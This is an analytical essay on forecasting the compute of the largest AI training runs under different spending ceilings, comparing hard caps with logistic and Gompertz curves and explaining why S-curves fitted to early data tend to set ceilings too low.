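Comparing ceilings is easier with everything else held fixed. The baseline assumes that the largest run of mid-2026 costs $1 billion, and that each year costs grow by a factor of 3.5 and price-performance by a factor of 1.49. Both growth rates are Epoch AI's current estimates. Grok 4's 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in mid-2025 then becomes 1.5×10¹⁸ in mid-2026, so the $1 billion run uses 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP. The next table shows the compute of the largest run in the middle of each year under three hard caps, constant in dollars.

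| Ceiling on one run | Share of US GDP | Reached in | FLOP in 2030 | FLOP in 2035 | FLOP in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 0.1% | Early 2029 | 2.2×10²⁹ | 1.6×10³⁰ | 1.2×10³¹ |
| $300 billion | 1% | Early 2031 | 1.1×10³⁰ | 1.6×10³¹ | 1.2×10³² |
| $1.5 trillion | 5% | Spring 2032 | 1.1×10³⁰ | 8.1×10³¹ | 6.0×10³² |
| None | | | 1.1×10³⁰ | 4.3×10³³ | 1.7×10³⁷ |

In 2030 the two higher ceilings make no difference, because the training run costs $150 billion, less than either ceiling. By 2035 spending is flat under all three ceilings, and compute differs by the same ratio as the ceilings. Without a ceiling, the 2035 run would cost $79 trillion.

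This is an illustration, not a forecast, and its figures for 2030 are high. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, projects that if trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will need 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of publication. A thousand times Grok 4's compute is 5×10²⁹ FLOP, half the baseline's figure. The run under the $30 billion ceiling would just fit on the largest single campus Epoch AI considered, but a run of 1.1×10³⁰ FLOP would have to be spread over several sites. A six-month run that costs $150 billion implies a cluster worth more than $900 billion, which now looks very unlikely by 2030. Limits on power and construction may well slow growth before a $300 billion ceiling does.

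The starting cost has little effect. If the first run costs $2 billion instead of $1 billion, spending reaches each ceiling about seven months earlier, and compute after that is the same. The growth rate has a larger but temporary effect. If spending grows 2.4 times a year, the 2030 run costs only $33 billion and spending doesn't reach $300 billion until the start of 2033, but the figures for 2035 and 2040 don't change.

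### What a tenfold higher ceiling is worth

A tenfold higher spending ceiling prolongs fast growth by only 1.8 years. But once spending is flat on both paths, better chips take 5.8 years to make up the tenfold difference, or 8.3 years if price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed. How much sooner a higher ceiling makes a training run affordable depends on the run's size.

| Ceiling | 10³⁰ FLOP affordable in | 10³¹ FLOP | 10³² FLOP |
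|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 2034 | 2040 | 2045 |
| $300 billion | 2030 | 2034 | 2040 |
| $1.5 trillion | 2030 | 2031 | 2036 |
| None | 2030 | 2031 | 2033 |

The full 5.8 years applies only to amounts of compute reached after spending has hit both ceilings. Raising the ceiling from $30 billion to $300 billion brings a run of 10³⁰ FLOP forward by just under four years, because spending on the higher path is still growing when it reaches that amount. Raising it further to $1.5 trillion doesn't change that date. The dispute over whether the ceiling is 1% or 5% of GDP therefore matters for forecasts of when a run will reach 10³² FLOP, but not 10³⁰.

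By 2040, two assumptions that get much less attention than the ceiling matter about as much. One is how fast chips improve. If price-performance doubles only every 2.5 years, compute in 2040 is 5.5 times lower under every ceiling. A $300 billion ceiling with faster chip improvement gives slightly more compute than a $1.5 trillion ceiling with slower improvement.

The other is what happens after spending reaches the ceiling. If spending in the baseline kept growing by 20% a year after reaching $300 billion, as in Epoch AI's median scenario, the 2040 training run would cost about $1.7 trillion, more than under the hard cap of 5% of GDP. Slow growth past a low ceiling can therefore cancel most of the ceiling's effect. If the ceiling instead rises with the economy, by 3% a year, compute in 2040 is about 50% larger than under a fixed ceiling.

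### How the shape of the curve changes the path

Spending would reach a hard cap of $300 billion in early 2031. With the same ceiling and initial growth, spending at that point would be about half the ceiling on a logistic curve and about an eighth on a Gompertz curve. The table also includes the curve from the Direct Approach.

| Curve, with a ceiling of $300 billion | Cost of a run in early 2031 | FLOP in 2030 | FLOP in 2035 | FLOP in 2040 |
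|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | $300 billion | 1.1×10³⁰ | 1.6×10³¹ | 1.2×10³² |
| Direct Approach | $190 billion | 8.7×10²⁹ | 1.6×10³¹ | 1.2×10³² |
| Logistic | $150 billion | 7.4×10²⁹ | 1.6×10³¹ | 1.2×10³² |
| Gompertz | $37 billion | 2.1×10²⁹ | 7.4×10³⁰ | 9.2×10³¹ |

When a hard cap would bind, the logistic curve is at half its ceiling, provided the ceiling is far above present spending. The Gompertz curve is at a share of its ceiling equal to the starting share (present spending divided by the ceiling) raised to the power 1/e, about 0.37. This share is 29% for a $30 billion ceiling, 12% for $300 billion and 7% for $1.5 trillion. Raising a Gompertz ceiling therefore has little effect on near-term spending. Raising it from $300 billion to $1.5 trillion increases the cost of the 2030 run from $28 billion to $38 billion.

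The choice among the first three curves matters little, since they differ by a third or less in 2030 and agree by 2035. Choosing a Gompertz curve changes the projection much more. In 2030 it gives slightly less compute than a hard cap set ten times lower, and its spending doesn't reach half of the $300 billion ceiling until the start of 2036.

Past costs offer some evidence against the Gompertz curve. Traced backwards from a $1 billion run with costs growing 3.5 times a year, the curve implies that the largest run of mid-2020 cost about $170. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million. A plain exponential with the same growth gives $540,000, which is too low by a factor of eight, compared with 27,000 for the Gompertz curve. A Gompertz curve can pass through both GPT-3's cost and the $1 billion run if growth has already slowed to 1.9 times a year, but that is well below Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5. The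 calculation uses only two points, one of them hypothetical, but growth that is still this fast is hard to reconcile with a curve that bends so early.

### Why past costs can't reveal a logistic ceiling

No such test works for a logistic curve, which is almost exponential while spending is far below the ceiling. The $1 billion run is at 0.3% of a $300 billion ceiling, so the ceiling lowers the yearly growth in spending from 3.50 times to 3.49 times.

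Cost estimates are too imprecise to reveal the early slowdown of a logistic curve. Epoch AI warned that the true costs in its 2023 data could be several times larger or smaller than its estimates. Even with 124 systems, the 90% interval for the growth rate ran from 0.37 to 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, around an estimate of 0.49. The lower end is 24% below the estimate, and a logistic's growth rate falls by that much only when spending reaches 24% of the ceiling.

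A logistic curve can be hard to distinguish from an exponential even at its midpoint. *Distinguishing logistic curves* plots a logistic up to that point beside an exponential whose growth rate is 31% lower than the logistic's initial rate, and the two nearly coincide on a linear scale. With noisy data, a forecaster could conclude that a curve already at half its ceiling has no ceiling.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain the problem in general terms. ("Sigmoid" is another name for an S-shaped curve.) They write the growth of any such curve as:

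growth rate = k × H(y)

Here y is the present level, k is the initial growth rate, and H is a damping function that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. Early data contain plenty of information about k but almost none about H, because H is still close to 1. After the midpoint, new data help to locate the ceiling but add little information about k.

More precise data wouldn't necessarily reveal the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues describe a curve where H stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, then falls in a straight line to 0. Below that point, curves with different ceilings can be identical, so even infinitely many perfect measurements there couldn't distinguish them. A hard cap is the extreme case, because it has no effect on spending until spending reaches it.

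A logistic curve has only three parameters, so in principle three perfect measurements are enough to find its ceiling. But this works only if the process is logistic, and a forecaster who assumes it is gets the ceiling more from that assumption than from the data. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated epidemics, each spreading through a small group and a much larger one. The case counts are indistinguishable for 18 days and then diverge sharply, because the larger groups differ in immunity and incubation time.

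Training costs may have a similar structure, because their funders keep changing. Donors funded OpenAI at first, then Microsoft invested billions, and today revenue and outside investors pay for much of the industry's growth. How quickly one group raised its spending is weak evidence of how much the next group can afford.

### Forecasts from S-curves fitted too early

Forecasters fit S-curves to early data anyway, and they tend to set the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that fits usually place the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling near twice the present level. In another of their simulated epidemics, the estimated midpoint moved forward with the forecast date until the real midpoint, around day 20. For a $1 billion training run, the same tendency would put the ceiling at about $2 billion. If the true ceiling were $300 billion, compute projections for later years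 would be 150 times too low, a gap equal to more than twelve years of chip improvement.

Real forecasts have failed in this way. Sandberg and colleagues describe decades of predictions that world oil production was about to peak, and a July 2020 paper that expected COVID-19 to end with 14 million infections worldwide. The true number was already more than ten times higher when Sandberg and colleagues wrote. Theodore Modis, in a section of *Forecasting* (2020), explains that the bias arises because a fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. Larger errors in the data let the curve flatten even earlier and lower, which makes the bias worse.

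Forecasters could have made the same mistake with training costs. The record cost barely rose from AlphaGo Zero to Minerva, so an S-curve fitted to that period would probably have put the ceiling at a few million dollars, roughly a hundredth of what Grok 4 cost.

A recent AI example is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, in which Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. They found a midpoint of 6 June 2025, already eight months in the past. Because they fitted the horizons and not their logarithms, the few longest ones dominated the result. They presented the logistic as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a forecast, and agreed that the data couldn't rule out either curve.

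The next model released was far above their curve, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reproduces METR's chart with models up to May 2026, and growth still looks exponential. By November, METR's estimate of the doubling time had shortened, whereas on a logistic curve past its midpoint it would lengthen.

Ge and colleagues also explain how a trend that looks exponential can hide S-curves. They prove that when several technologies each follow a logistic curve and multiply each other's effects, the product can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one matures. They estimate that the basic abilities of language models passed their midpoint in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. If spending has a similar structure, with a new source of money arriving as each old one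 runs out, a forecaster needs to know how many sources are left, which the past trend doesn't show.

A visible slowdown wouldn't establish whether growth will level off either. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to Spanish COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, when growth had already begun to slow under lockdown. Their 95% range included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth, and the model gave only a 26% chance that cases would peak under the existing measures. Cases peaked about three weeks later, perhaps because Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March. The uncertainty remained when they replaced the real cases with error-free artificial data.

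In their model, a bend in the curve can mean that growth is about to end, or only that it is changing to a slower exponential rate. The same could be true of AI spending. If growth in the industry's investment falls to 20% a year in 2028, we won't be able to tell from the figures alone whether spending is approaching a ceiling or has settled into slower growth that could last for decades. On the baseline, assuming slower exponential growth instead of a ceiling raised the 2040 projection by more than a fivefold increase in the ceiling did.

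### How much of the curve a forecaster needs

S-curve forecasts work when the data cover enough of the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic to the total oil the US has extracted by traditional methods. The data cover 85% of the curve, and the estimated ceiling has a margin of error of only 2.8% at 95% confidence.

Logistic fits quickly lose precision as the data cover less of the curve. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, based on about 35,000 fits to simulated data, gives a rule of thumb for cases where the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%. Training cost data fall far short of both conditions, since with a $300 billion ceiling they cover about 0.3% of the curve so far, and single estimates are often wrong by a factor of two.

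Epidemic studies reach similar conclusions. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, on the Zika outbreaks in Brazil, found that estimates of the final number of cases stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found that some early data on logistic growth don't produce a closed 95% confidence region, so at least one parameter is unbounded above or below.

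If spending follows the baseline's logistic curve, it reaches half of a $300 billion ceiling in early 2031. A forecaster who waited to infer the ceiling from the data would learn it at about the time a hard cap would have stopped growth.

Outside knowledge can replace some of the missing data. The Zika study got better results when it fixed the turning point in advance, based on the seasonal fall in Brazil's mosquito numbers to a low level from May. Sandberg and colleagues also found that knowing the growth rate improved estimates of the ceiling. With five noisy points from before the midpoint, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known, against a true value of 1. But this test makes the method look better than it is, because they assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, so ignoring the data would also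 have given an average of 1.

Outside knowledge is more useful for forecasting spending than AI capabilities, because the economy limits what anyone can pay. Astral Codex Ten suggests that someone who knows nothing about a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. If the present era of AI is dated from 2019, this gives seven more years, with a 22% chance of less than two. Seven more years of growth at 3.5 times a year would raise the cost of a $1 billion training run to $6.4 trillion, or about a fifth of today's US GDP. Almost everyone who has studied the question would expect the trend to end sooner, and they can reach that conclusion without fitting a curve.

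### Rules for choosing and reporting a ceiling

- Say what the ceiling applies to. A 90-day run that costs $300 billion needs a cluster worth nearly $4 trillion, or about 12% of US GDP, so "1% of GDP" sounds far more modest than the investment behind it. A forecast that gives only a dollar figure leaves readers to guess which of the two it means.

- Take the ceiling from something other than past training costs, such as company finances, expected revenue or the supply of power. Name who is supposed to pay, because a company, a group of investors and a government have different limits.

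- If there is no alternative to fitting an S-curve, treat the fitted ceiling as a lower bound. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, estimates that he had made 15,000 to 20,000 such fits over 22 years. His advice is to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data and, if there is good reason to, prefer the fit with the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues add an exception. If growth starts to meet resistance at a very low level, the fitted ceiling may be too high.

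- Report results for several ceilings, at least a factor of ten apart. If investment in 2030 is as uncertain as Epoch AI judged, by a factor of about 300, a single central ceiling hides a range worth 14 years of chip improvement on flat paths.

- Use a hard cap for simplicity, but halve its spending around the date when it binds if a gradual approach seems more realistic. Use a Gompertz curve only with evidence that growth is already slowing.

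- State what spending does after it reaches the ceiling, and how fast chips improve. "One run, $300 billion in 2026 dollars, then 3% a year, with price-performance growing 1.49 times a year" is enough for someone else to reproduce the later part of the projection.

- Check the compute against physical limits in the same year. If a run under the ceiling needs more power or chips than anyone expects to exist, the ceiling isn't what limits the forecast, and raising or lowering it will give a false impression of how uncertain the result is.
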